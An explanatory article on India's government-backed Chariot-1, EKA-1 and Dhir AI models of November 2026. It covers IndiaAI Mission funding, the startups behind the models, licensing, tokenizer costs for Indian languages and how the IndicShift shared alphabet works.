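# Chariot-1 and India's Government-Backed AI Models of November 2026

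## What did India launch in November 2026?

In November 2026, the Indian government presented Chariot-1, EKA-1 and Dhir, artificial intelligence models that three Indian startups built with public support. The support came from the IndiaAI Mission, which dates from 2024 and has a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (Rs 103.72 billion). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the programme. On 3 November, the ministry unveiled EKA-1, from the Bengaluru company Soket AI, and two sizes of Dhir, from ZenteiQ. Chariot-1, from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, followed on 25 November. Soket AI made EKA-1 publicly available to download at the start of December.

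All of the models handle Indian languages as well as English, and officials call them sovereign. Strictly, a sovereign model is one that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission, and a model can meet one of these conditions but not another. People also use the word much more loosely.

### The basic terms, with Chariot-1 as the example

A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. In a white paper on these models, India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says their practical advantage is that nobody has to train a separate model from scratch for each task. The drawback, it says, is that influence concentrates in whoever makes the design and training choices. A government worried about this has an obvious reason to want a few foundation models of its own.

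Chariot-1's language model works on text split into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, or sometimes single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text. The model then writes one token at a time. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A long answer therefore takes more computation than a short one, and so does an answer in a language that the tokenizer splits into many small pieces, as it often does with Indian languages.

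Parameters are the numbers that a model learns during training. Chariot-1's language model has about 11 billion of them, of which 4 billion are active for any one token, according to Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. Two numbers are necessary because the model is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces some of the layers with a bank of smaller sub-networks, the experts, and adds a router, which also learns during training. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few that score highest. The rest do nothing until a token comes along that suits them. (The name oversells the idea a little. Nobody appoints one expert for Hindi and another for law, and what the experts end up specialising in is often hard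 to describe.)

Chariot-1 normally has to keep all 11 billion parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed next. At two bytes each, they take up a bit over 21 gigabytes. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, usually estimated at two operations each per token. By that estimate, Chariot-1 needs about 8 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need about 21 billion.

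Faisal also lists three sizes of the model: 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. The 4 billion active parameters must refer to the largest, since the other two have fewer than 4 billion in total. Any comparison between "Chariot-1" and another model depends on which of the three sizes is meant.

MeitY said that Chariot pre-trained both its language model and its speech model from scratch in India, according to the news agency IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The model predicts each next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Pre-training is *from scratch* if the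 parameters were random at the start. A cheaper alternative is continued pre-training, where a developer trains someone else's finished model further, for instance on Indian-language text. This can produce a good Hindi model, but the developer usually inherits the original tokenizer and licence, and cannot undo choices about data that the original maker may never have disclosed.

MeitY's description of Chariot-1, as reported by IANS, covers pre-training but does not mention fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage in which developers train a model on example answers so that it follows instructions. A model that has only been pre-trained just continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

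A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters, also called weights. This is less than full open source, because the training data and code can stay private. The licence determines what users may legally do with the weights.

### 3 November: EKA-1 and Dhir

The ministry presented the first three models together on a Tuesday. They share a sponsor but have little else in common. EKA-1 is meant to run on servers, while Dhir is small enough to run on a phone.

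EKA-1, from Soket AI (Soket Labs Technology and Research Private Limited), is designed for mathematics, programming, reasoning and "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The *EKA-1 Technical Report* gives its size as 26.3 billion parameters, about 3.6 billion of them active. EKA-1 is two and a half times as large as the biggest Chariot-1 but does slightly less arithmetic per token, because its router selects only 6 of 128 experts.

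Press reports differ on how many languages EKA-1 covers. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) summarises an official statement that mentions English and all 22 scheduled languages, which are those listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. An ANI news agency report, published as webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026), gives more than 100 Indian and international languages, plus programming languages. The figure of more than 100 is almost certainly a misreading, since Soket AI counts 39 natural languages and 100 programming languages in its training data.

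Sources also differ on the amount of training text. ANI reported 7.5 trillion tokens, while Soket AI's own report gives 6.5 trillion for pre-training. The extra trillion may come from the later stages in which Soket AI trained the model to handle longer documents.

ZenteiQ AiTech Innovations made Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B, which have about 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models. According to ANI, ZenteiQ trained them from scratch on Google's cloud, using Google's specialised chips, called TPUs. They work in English and 10 Indian languages, and they run without an internet connection on the mobile hardware that ZenteiQ tested. According to IANS, the Mission intends them for answering questions from a set of documents, finding information and automating services in defence, government, industry and education, especially where connections are poor or the data is sensitive.

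ZenteiQ offers a compressed version of Dhir 2B in a 1.21-gigabyte file, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026). The compression stores each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, so the two billion parameters in the model's name would take up one gigabyte, roughly the size of the file. A phone needs more than 1.21 gigabytes of memory to run the model, according to the same article, because the software and the stored conversation also take up room. Dhir reads and writes text only.

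Both companies emphasized offline use. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) led with air-gapped use, on machines with no connection to outside networks. S. Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary and most senior official, told ANI that businesses in India had so far made little use of AI inside their own systems and that models like these could change that.

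### 25 November: Chariot-1

Krishnan also opened the Chariot-1 launch on Wednesday 25 November at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. An ANI report, published on webindia123 as *AI regulation papers in final stages, to be released shortly* (2026), is time-stamped 9.11 pm that day and quotes him answering a question on the sidelines of the launch. Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (2026) gives the date as Thursday 26 November, probably because the ministry issued its statement that day.

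Chariot was already using the name Chariot-1 before the November launch. On 22 October it announced Chariot-1-ASR Realtime, a speech recogniser that turns speech into text as the speaker talks. The company said it was built on its "Chariot-1 foundation speech model" (Odisha Diary, *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs*, 2026).

According to IANS, the ministry launched two models in November, a language model and a text-to-speech model for English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Gujarati, Punjabi and Odia. Parth Sarthi, a co-founder of Chariot, instead described "one model, a backbone that powers all these different applications" to ANI, and included speech recognition among the applications. Most likely, Chariot uses one basic design and adapts it separately for text, speech generation and speech recognition, which would make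 the two descriptions compatible.

India Blooms' *Move over global AI giants?* (2026) incorrectly says Chariot-1 supports speech in 11 Indian languages. The model supports speech in 10 Indian languages and English.

The other error is larger. Faisal called Chariot-1 India's first home-grown foundation models built from scratch under the IndiaAI Mission. Dhir alone refutes this, since it meets every one of those conditions and came out three weeks earlier. Without the conditions the claim does worse still:

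- Sarvam AI had launched its 2-billion-parameter Sarvam-1 by 2025, as *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India’s own foundation model* records.
- BharatGen, a consortium under IIT Bombay, had built the 2.9-billion-parameter Param-1, which the Department of Science and Technology lists among its releases.
- By February 2026 the Mission's own launches included two much larger Sarvam models, of 30 and 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen's 17-billion-parameter Param2, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*.

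In July, government minister Ashwini Vaishnaw named the Sarvam and BharatGen models in Parliament, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

### What anyone can download

ZenteiQ has been the clearest of the three companies. On 3 November it said it was releasing Dhir's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence through AIKosh, the government's online repository of AI models and datasets. This highly permissive licence lets anyone use the model, alter it and sell products that contain it, if they pass on the licence and the notices. ZenteiQ promised technical documentation along with the weights, but its full technical report had not appeared when Makhana Mornings checked the next day.

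EKA-1 took longer to become available. On 3 November, according to ANI, Krishnan spoke as if all three models were already on AIKosh, but the official statement, as IANS reported it, said only that AIKosh *can* make them accessible. The open weights came about four weeks later. On 3 December the trade publication Evertiq reported, from a Soket AI press release, that the company had "now launched" them (*Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India*, 2026). The download, which consists of the tokenizer and the fine-tuned model, is on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish. Soket AI calls EKA-1 open, but neither the abstract of its technical report nor Evertiq's article names a licence. This hardly matters to a researcher who wants to test the model, but banks, which are among Soket AI's target customers, would need to know the terms before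 building a product on it.

There is even less evidence that Chariot-1 was openly released. According to IANS and the Free Press Journal, the ministry's statement uses the word "open-source" to describe IndicShift, Chariot's method for writing Indian scripts in a shared alphabet. Their accounts, and those of ANI and Faisal, don't mention a download or a licence for the models themselves.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Languages | Purpose | Download and licence |
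|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 | Soket AI | 26.3 billion, about 3.6 billion active | English, the 22 scheduled languages and others | Mathematics, code, reasoning, multi-step tasks | Hugging Face, since about 1 December; no licence named at release |
| Dhir 2B | ZenteiQ | About 2 billion | English and 10 Indian languages | Offline work with documents, on phones and other local devices | AIKosh; Apache 2.0 |
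| Dhir 5B | ZenteiQ | About 5 billion | English and 10 Indian languages | As for Dhir 2B | AIKosh; Apache 2.0 |
| Chariot-1 language model | Chariot | 10.7 billion, about 4 billion active; also 1.7 billion and 745 million | English and 10 Indian languages | Text generation, from data centres down to phones | No download or licence announced at launch |
| Chariot-1 Text-to-Speech | Chariot | No figure at launch | English and 10 Indian languages | Reading text aloud | No download or licence announced at launch |

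The gap in the last two rows limits what outsiders can check. Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun Soket AI's or ZenteiQ's tests on the published weights. Chariot-1's launch figures come from Chariot and the ministry, and outsiders can't verify them until the company publishes the weights or opens some other access to the models.

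## Who built the models, and how did the government choose and pay them?

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, which supported all three companies, in March 2024. Its budget is Rs 10,372 crore (a crore is 10 million) over five years, according to *Sarvam AI India*, a blog post by the stockbroker GoPocket. DeepLearning.AI's *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* (2025) puts the budget at $1.2 billion. It also reports that American AI startups raised $97 billion in venture capital in 2024, while Indian ones raised $780.5 million, which helps explain why the government stepped in. Spread evenly over five years, the Mission's budget is about $240 million a year, nearly a third of what Indian AI startups raised in 2024.

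Models are one of seven things the Mission pays for, along with computing power, datasets, applications, skills, finance for startups, and safety. The cabinet's plan gave the largest share of the money, a little over two-fifths, to computing power.

Officials mostly report progress on the Mission's other parts as counts. AIKosh, the Mission's repository, held 367 datasets in May 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI*. By February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models, according to a background note from PIB, the government's press bureau. For applications, the Mission runs hackathons with public bodies such as the Geological Survey of India and the National Cancer Grid, according to Tech Observer. By July 2026 these had led to 62 prototypes, and public institutions were using 20 AI systems.

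The skills programme looks much further behind. In July 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the Mission had awarded 686 fellowships to undergraduate, postgraduate and doctoral students, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*. Another PIB note describes the government as supporting 13,500 students (8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students), but that must be a target, and the Mission had reached about 5 percent of it.

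### From proposal to model

The ministry invited proposals for Indian foundation models in early 2025. It received 67 at first, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. In April it chose Sarvam AI to build a 70-billion-parameter model. In May it added three more startups: Soket AI, the voice company Gnani.ai, and Gan AI, which made software for generating personalised video and speech.

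By February 2026 the Mission had received over 500 proposals and chosen 12 startups, according to PIB. ZenteiQ and BharatGen were among them.

In July, Vaishnaw gave Parliament a total of 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. The 12 large ones are probably the same 12 that PIB had listed in February. If so, "large" is just the name of a funding category, because ZenteiQ is on that list and both of its Dhir models are small. (Even the name of the category varies. ANI's July report has "large language models", and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) has "large multimodal models", which handle images or sound as well as text.)

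A successful applicant then needs GPUs, the specialised chips on which most developers train AI models. The Mission, which owns few GPUs itself, has approved 15 providers that rent them out in their data centres, and it subsidises the rent, by up to 40 percent for ordinary applicants. This shared pool passed 34,000 GPUs in May 2025, according to Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*.

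The government has also ordered a machine for its own data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations per second. It would match about 1,100 Nvidia H100s, the chip that Soket AI used, if the ministry counts operations in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

By July 2026 the Mission had approved about 9.3 million GPU-hours (93.18 lakh) of subsidised computing for 237 projects, an average of some 39,000 per project. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

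The total of 9.3 million GPU-hours is modest. Soket AI alone received the use of 1,536 H100 GPUs, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026). Running around the clock, these would use up an average project's allowance in 26 hours and the entire total in a little over eight months.

The figure of 93.18 lakh GPU hours given to Parliament probably leaves out the largest awards to model builders. Business Today (2026) put BharatGen's award at Rs 989 crore, which is nearly a tenth of the Mission's budget. If that money had bought all 93.18 lakh hours, each would have cost over Rs 1,000, several times the usual price of an hour on an H100. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power India has put into foundation models.

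What the government gets in return is less clear. The junior minister Jitin Prasada told Parliament in August that applicants keep the intellectual property in their models, so the state can't simply take over Chariot-1 or EKA-1, or give the training code to another company. It could still protect its interests through a contract or a shareholding, and Soket AI's funding round suggests that the Mission treats some of its support as an investment.

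### The three companies

Abhishek Upperwal, the chief executive of Soket AI, and Mayank Singh, a professor, founded the company in 2019, before most people had heard of large language models. It changed direction after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited India in June 2023, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Soket AI Labs Becomes the First Indian Startup to Build Solutions*. Altman said during the visit that a small team had no hope of competing with OpenAI at training foundation models, but that it should try anyway. Soket AI started with small models and got its computing power through startup programmes run by Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

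Upperwal and Singh then spent two years asking venture capitalists to fund a foundation model, according to CFi.CN. Most preferred companies that build applications on other people's models, and doubted that an Indian foundation model could succeed. The best argument for the Mission is that when private investors won't fund such an experiment, the government has to if anyone in India is to find out whether it works.

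ZenteiQ's founder, Sashikumaar Ganesan, is a professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru who works on computational science. The company originally proposed a model for science and engineering to the Mission, but Dhir is a more ordinary product for office tasks. It may be a step towards the scientific model, or ZenteiQ may have found it easier to sell to offices than to laboratories.

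Chariot is a startup in Noida, near Delhi, that Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan founded in 2026, according to Faisal. Both studied at Stanford. In a press release that Odisha Diary published in October, the company describes them as former researchers from Google DeepMind and from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The ministry called Chariot one of the first four teams that the Mission selected, in its statement on Chariot-1 as reported by IANS, but the Mission made those selections in April and May 2025, before Chariot existed.

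The first four companies the government chose were Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan AI. Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt* confirms that Sarvam came first and the other three followed together.

Bhooshan is almost certainly the link between Gan AI and Chariot, since he founded and ran Gan AI before he started Chariot. The dates also fit. In February 2026 PIB listed Gan AI among the 12 winners and did not list Chariot, but in November the ministry included Chariot among the first four. Speech is a large part of Chariot's business, as it already was at Gan AI.

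So Chariot very probably took over Gan AI's place. Gan AI may have changed its name and brought in Sarthi, in which case "founded in 2026" is true only of the brand. Or Bhooshan may have started a separate company, and the Mission transferred the award to it. The second possibility would matter more, because the Mission would have given public support to a company that had never competed for it.

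At the launch, Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, did not discuss any of this. According to ANI's report on webindia123, he spoke of "two young graduates from India" who had studied at Stanford, worked in leading laboratories and come home. Sarthi credited the Mission with getting the company its GPUs.

### Soket AI's $27 million

Soket AI has disclosed more about its finances than the other two companies, so it is the best example of how the Mission funds companies. At the start of December it announced a $27 million seed round (the first substantial investment in a startup), led by the Mission. The other investors were Finserv Intelligence (through the lender Bajaj Finance), Pennant Technologies, Finvolve and India Accelerator, according to the company's press release, which webindia123 published as *IndiaAI Mission-backed startup Soket AI raises USD 27 million seed round* (2026). Business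 Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) has the same facts, but much of its wording matches the release, so it adds little independent confirmation.

About $21 million of the $27 million came as computing time and data storage rather than cash, and private investors put in the other $6 million, according to CFi.CN. The press release does not give this split, but earlier announcements support it. Pennant said in November that it was investing $2 million, according to webindia123's *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026). Pennant and Bajaj Finance together invested about $4 million, according to Bipsiq's *Soket AI Raises $4 Million from Bajaj Finance and Pennant Technologies* (2026). That leaves about $2 million for Finvolve and India Accelerator, which is plausible for two smaller investors.

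At $2 per H100 hour, a plausible market price, $21 million would run Soket AI's 1,536 chips for a little over nine months. That is a useful amount of computing power for a small laboratory, but the company can't pay salaries with it, so the $6 million in cash has to cover everything else.

In an ordinary seed round, investors receive shares or a right to shares later. If the Mission received the same for its $21 million, the government has a stake in a company that hopes to sell to defence and other public bodies. Soket AI's announcement does not include the size of any government stake or the company's valuation in the round. Both figures would help taxpayers judge whether the Mission got a good deal, and would help rivals that may have to bid against Soket AI for government contracts.

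CFi.CN also reports several details that are missing from the press release. Soket AI has a team of 20 and works with organisations in defence, banking and financial technology, none of which pays it yet. It is negotiating with investors for more than $200 million in further funding. It plans a 120-billion-parameter model for the first quarter of 2027 and plans to attempt a trillion-parameter model in the second half of that year. The same article lists EKA-1's licence as Apache 2.0, the same as Dhir's. If this is correct, banks can build products on EKA-1 without asking Soket AI for permission.

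These details come from a short second-hand summary in Chinese, so they are less reliable than the total or the list of investors, but they agree with the press release where the two overlap. According to the release, Soket AI is already using EKA-1 to train a "much larger model" for mathematics, code and reasoning, and wants to reach a trillion parameters eventually. The release gives no dates for either.

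Developers commonly use a small model to help train a larger one by having it write practice problems and check answers, or by copying its parameters into the larger model as a starting point. Soket AI has not explained which it means.

The trillion-parameter plan looks very ambitious for 20 people. Soket AI could keep the number of active parameters low, so computing power may not be the main obstacle. But a bigger model needs more and better data and has to be spread over more chips, and each failure wastes more of the budget. If the $200 million arrives, it would help with all of this.

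### Promises, delays and criticism

Soket AI agreed to build the 120-billion-parameter model when the Mission chose the company in May 2025. Outlook Business called the model India's first open-source model of that size. Eighteen months later, Soket AI has released a model less than a quarter as large, and it now expects to deliver the larger one almost two years after its selection.

The other early winners have mixed records:

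| Team | Chosen | Planned in 2025 | Launched by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | April 2025 | 70 billion parameters, with reasoning and voice | Models of 30 and 105 billion parameters |
| Soket AI | May 2025 | 120 billion parameters | EKA-1, with 26.3 billion |
| Gnani.ai | May 2025 | 14 billion parameters, for voice | A speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI, probably now Chariot | May 2025 | 70 billion parameters | Chariot-1, with up to 10.7 billion |

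Sarvam AI expected to finish in 2025 and launched a few months late, in February 2026, but it built a larger model than it had planned. Chariot's largest model is less than a sixth of the size Gan AI had proposed.

A smaller model can be as good as a larger one. Outlook Business wrote in 2025 that more parameters make an AI more powerful, but that is only a rough rule, and developers have since learned to get much more out of small models. A company that noticed this halfway through would be right to change its plans. But the Mission chose these teams partly on what they said they would build. If it agreed to smaller models, it should explain why, so that the companies it rejected can see that everyone was offered the same terms.

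Vaishnaw set the startups a harder goal than size. Each was to rank among the top five in the world in its field, according to Analytics India Magazine. He called the targets "bold but within reach", according to Outlook Business. The difficulty depends on the field. Chariot might plausibly reach the top five in Indian-language speech, where it has few serious competitors, but Soket AI chose mathematics, code and reasoning, where it competes with the major AI companies.

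In November 2026 Sarvam AI, the Mission's first choice, announced a service for running open-weight models, including several from China. Critics asked whether a company with preferential access to public GPUs should be building a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (2026), call the question legitimate and think that companies with public support must answer for the technology they were expected to develop. But they put more of the blame on policy, arguing that the government picks champions and counts the GPUs it has given them when it should be building a whole industry, including companies that specialise in running models efficiently.

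Most of the Mission's visible results still come from a handful of companies. The government's partial defence is that its 237 computing projects, 15 providers, hackathons and data laboratories support companies and researchers beyond the few it chose. But an average project gets only as much computing time as Soket AI's chips could use in just over a day, and the fellowships have barely started.

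Sarvam AI's decision also makes commercial sense, which is more awkward for the Mission. GoPocket points out that businesses won't pay for a model just because it is Indian when foreign companies offer multilingual models, some of them free. Soket AI's lack of paying customers fits this, but the company only released EKA-1's weights in December, so it is too early to conclude much. If customers prefer foreign models, subsidizing training will produce Indian models that few people use. The Mission could have government departments buy from the companies it funds, but then it would be paying both to build the models and to use them.

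Krishnan answered the doubters at the Chariot-1 launch, saying it had vindicated the Mission's faith in young Indian talent. Soket AI's experience partly supports him. Investors had told the company that an Indian foundation model was a bad bet, but it trained one from scratch on public GPUs with about 20 people. However, Vaishnaw set a higher bar in 2025 than finishing a model, and no one can tell from a launch whether Chariot-1 or EKA-1 is anywhere near the top five.

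## Why do Indian languages need more tokens, and what does IndicShift change?

Computers store text as bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the internet, an English letter takes one byte and a letter in an Indian script takes three. The Hindi letter न (na), for example, is stored as the bytes 224, 164 and 168. A tokenizer has to learn from examples that these three bytes belong together, and most tokenizers were trained mostly on English text.

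### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with the 256 possible bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" merge almost at once, "the" comes soon after, and common words end up as single tokens. Indian letters have to fit in the same limited vocabulary, and each needs two merges to become a single token.

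Tokenizers often have no tokens for the letters of Odia, the language of the eastern state of Odisha. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, gives the example of a 37-character sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". The tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens but none for Odia letters, so it encodes them byte by byte. It needs 99 tokens for the sentence, with three for each of 31 letters and signs and one for each of the other six characters. Shravan's own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of the same size, needs 21. The Indian company Sarvam AI reused Mistral's tokenizer in its model Sarvam-M, which therefore also encoded Odia byte by byte.

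The rules for splitting text cause a separate problem. As *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (Kapila and Bagavathy, 2026) explains, most Indian scripts are abugidas. Each consonant has a built-in vowel, which a writer changes by attaching a sign. Before BPE starts, a tokenizer usually cuts the text into words, and BPE can't merge across the cuts. The rule in OpenAI's GPT-2, which many later tokenizers copied, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. But Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, doesn't class vowel signs as letters, so the rule cuts नेपाली ("Nepali") into six pieces. According to the documentation of *Arkios Tokenizer*, a Nepali and English tokenizer, this keeps Nepali at or above about 4.7 tokens per word, however much Nepali text a tokenizer learns from. GPT-4o's rule counts vowel signs as part of the word.

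Even with a better rule, BPE can produce a token that starts with a stray vowel sign. Kapila and Bagavathy wrote a program that keeps these signs attached to their consonants, and it removed all the errors they had observed in Telugu, Tamil, Hindi and Gujarati. *AdaptTok-Indic* (2026) instead trains the tokenizer on Bengali and Hindi to predict where to split the text.

### What the extra tokens cost

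The standard measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

F = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Shravan ran 11 tokenizers over 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a test set with professional translations of the same sentences into many languages. In English, most tokenizers needed about 1.24 tokens per word. Across 11 Indian languages, the average was 10.43 tokens per word for Meta's Llama 3.1, 3.10 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and 2.14 for Sarvam-30B. GPT-OSS-120B has essentially the same tokenizer as GPT-4o.

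Fertility is useful for comparing tokenizers on one language but misleading for comparing languages. On OpenAI's tokenizer, Tamil has a fertility of 3.15 tokens per word, almost twice Hindi's 1.64. But Tamil expresses more in each word and needs fewer words, so the same sentences take only about a quarter more tokens in Tamil than in Hindi.

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, avoid this problem by dividing the number of tokens in one language by the number for the same sentences in English:

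P = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English

If P is 2, the text costs twice as much at the same price per token, a model's context window (the most text it can handle at once) holds half as much, and an answer takes about twice as long to write. The table shows their results for the ten Indian languages that Chariot-1 supports.

| Language | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
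|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 5.04 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 4.61 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Gujarati | 7.67 | 6.74 | 1.79 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 7.02 | 1.94 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 7.23 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 6.11 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Kannada | 8.87 | 6.93 | 1.98 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
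| Punjabi | 7.92 | 7.26 | 2.62 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 9.73 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

OpenAI had already removed most of the extra tokens for most of these languages between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, by doubling the vocabulary and learning it from more varied text. But Odia still needs five times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o. Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki, needs 13.7 times as many, slightly more than on GPT-4.

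Sarvam-1's tokenizer uses 17 percent more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does. This higher English count lowers the ratios in Sarvam-1's column, making it look a little better than it should. If both models are measured against GPT-4o's English count, Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-30B tie on Hindi.

Arimbur and colleagues also estimated the monthly cost of a hypothetical customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats, each with 800 input and 400 output tokens in English. On GPT-4o, the bot would cost Rs 56,640 a month in English, Rs 89,145 in Hindi and Rs 283,601 in Odia. These figures assume that the bot replies in the customer's language and that chats tokenize like the formal sentences in FLORES-200. Prices per token vary even more between models than tokenizers do, so they matter more when choosing a model on cost. In English, the same bot would cost about 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam-105B.

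Many Indians write in Hinglish, which is Hindi typed in Latin letters and mixed with English, and this avoids the problem. For social media posts in Hinglish, GPT-4o uses only 1.28 times as many tokens as for the English translations, and even GPT-4 uses only 1.36 times as many.

A bad tokenizer also makes training more expensive. On 60 million words of Odia, Mistral's tokenizer produced 984 million tokens and Shravan's produced 228 million, so a developer training on a fixed number of tokens could cover more than four times as much Odia text with Shravan's. For the same reason, a figure such as EKA-1's 6.5 trillion training tokens is a poor measure of the amount of text unless the tokenizer is known.

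### How IndicShift works

Chariot's IndicShift replaces the letters of different Indian scripts with a shared set. According to the ministry's statement, as IANS reported it, 350 shared letters cover 1,012 characters from 12 scripts. The statement does not include the table matching characters to letters. The following explanation is an inference from how Unicode arranges Indian scripts, and Chariot may do some of it differently.

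India had a shared code for its scripts long before IndicShift. Between 1986 and 1988, a committee under the Department of Electronics, a forerunner of MeitY, developed a standard named ISCII, which gave matching letters in different scripts the same number. Unicode later gave each script a block of numbers of its own, but based the consonants and vowels in each block on ISCII, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Indic Scripts and Languages*. Matching letters therefore sit at the same distance from the start of their blocks. The letter "ka" is an example (all numbers are in base 16):

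| Script | "ka" | Start of block | Distance | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari (Hindi, Marathi) | 0915 | 0900 | 15 | E0 A4 95 |
| Bengali | 0995 | 0980 | 15 | E0 A6 95 |
| Tamil | 0B95 | 0B80 | 15 | E0 AE 95 |

An ordinary tokenizer has to learn these three letters separately. With a shared alphabet, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The software identifies the script from the character's number and records it.
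2. It subtracts the start of the block, so that all three versions of "ka" become shared letter 15.
3. The tokenizer learns its merges from the shared letters, using text in all the languages together.
4. When the model writes in Tamil, the software adds the start of the Tamil block back: 0B80 + 15 = 0B95.

The savings come from step 3, since replacing letters one for one doesn't shorten words. Related languages share many words, often from Sanskrit. "Lotus" is *kamal* in Hindi (कमल) and Bengali (কমল) and *kamalam* in Tamil (கமலம்). In shared letters, the Hindi and Bengali words are identical, 15-2E-32, and the Tamil word begins with the same three letters. The three languages can then share one token instead of using one each, which frees space in the vocabulary for longer pieces of other words.

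To restore the original text from the shared letters, the software also needs to know the script, because letter 15 could be any of the three versions of "ka". The solution that adds the fewest tokens is a marker at the start of each stretch of text in one script. ISCII similarly used special codes to identify the script of the characters that followed. Each marker adds one token, which is trivial for a page of Tamil but less so for a message that alternates between scripts. The model also has to generate the right marker when it writes, since one wrong marker would put a whole Bengali answer into Tamil letters. IANS doesn't report how IndicShift handles any of this.

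Simple subtraction also fails for many characters:

- Tamil has no letters for *kha*, *ga* and *gha*, so those places in its block are empty. This does no harm to Tamil text, but Hindi text that comes out in Tamil letters by mistake would have holes in it.
- At distance 70, Devanagari has an abbreviation sign, Bengali has the Assamese letter *ra*, Gurmukhi (the script of Punjabi) has a sign for a nasal sound, and Tamil has the number ten. Merging these would be nonsense, so each needs its own shared letter.
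- Malayalam has *chillu* letters, consonants without the built-in vowel, which most other scripts write in a different way. Researchers at IIT Madras had the same difficulty when they designed Bharati, a common script for people to read and write, and they gave the *chillu* letters special characters, according to The Better India.

Exceptions like these probably explain why IndicShift has as many as 350 letters. The 12 scripts average 84 characters each, so if they matched perfectly, about 84 letters would be enough. Some of the 12 probably don't match at all. Chariot-1's ten Indian languages use only nine scripts. The other three scripts may well be Perso-Arabic (for Urdu), Ol Chiki and Meitei, which would complete the scripts of the 22 scheduled languages. Perso-Arabic and Ol Chiki, at least, don't follow the ISCII layout, so most of their letters would have to be added separately.

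Sharing letters can also merge words with different meanings. *Upanyas* means "novel" in Hindi, but the Kannada word with the same letters means "lecture". The model has to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. It already does this for languages with a common script, such as Hindi and Marathi, but would have to do so more often with IndicShift.

### How good are Chariot's figures?

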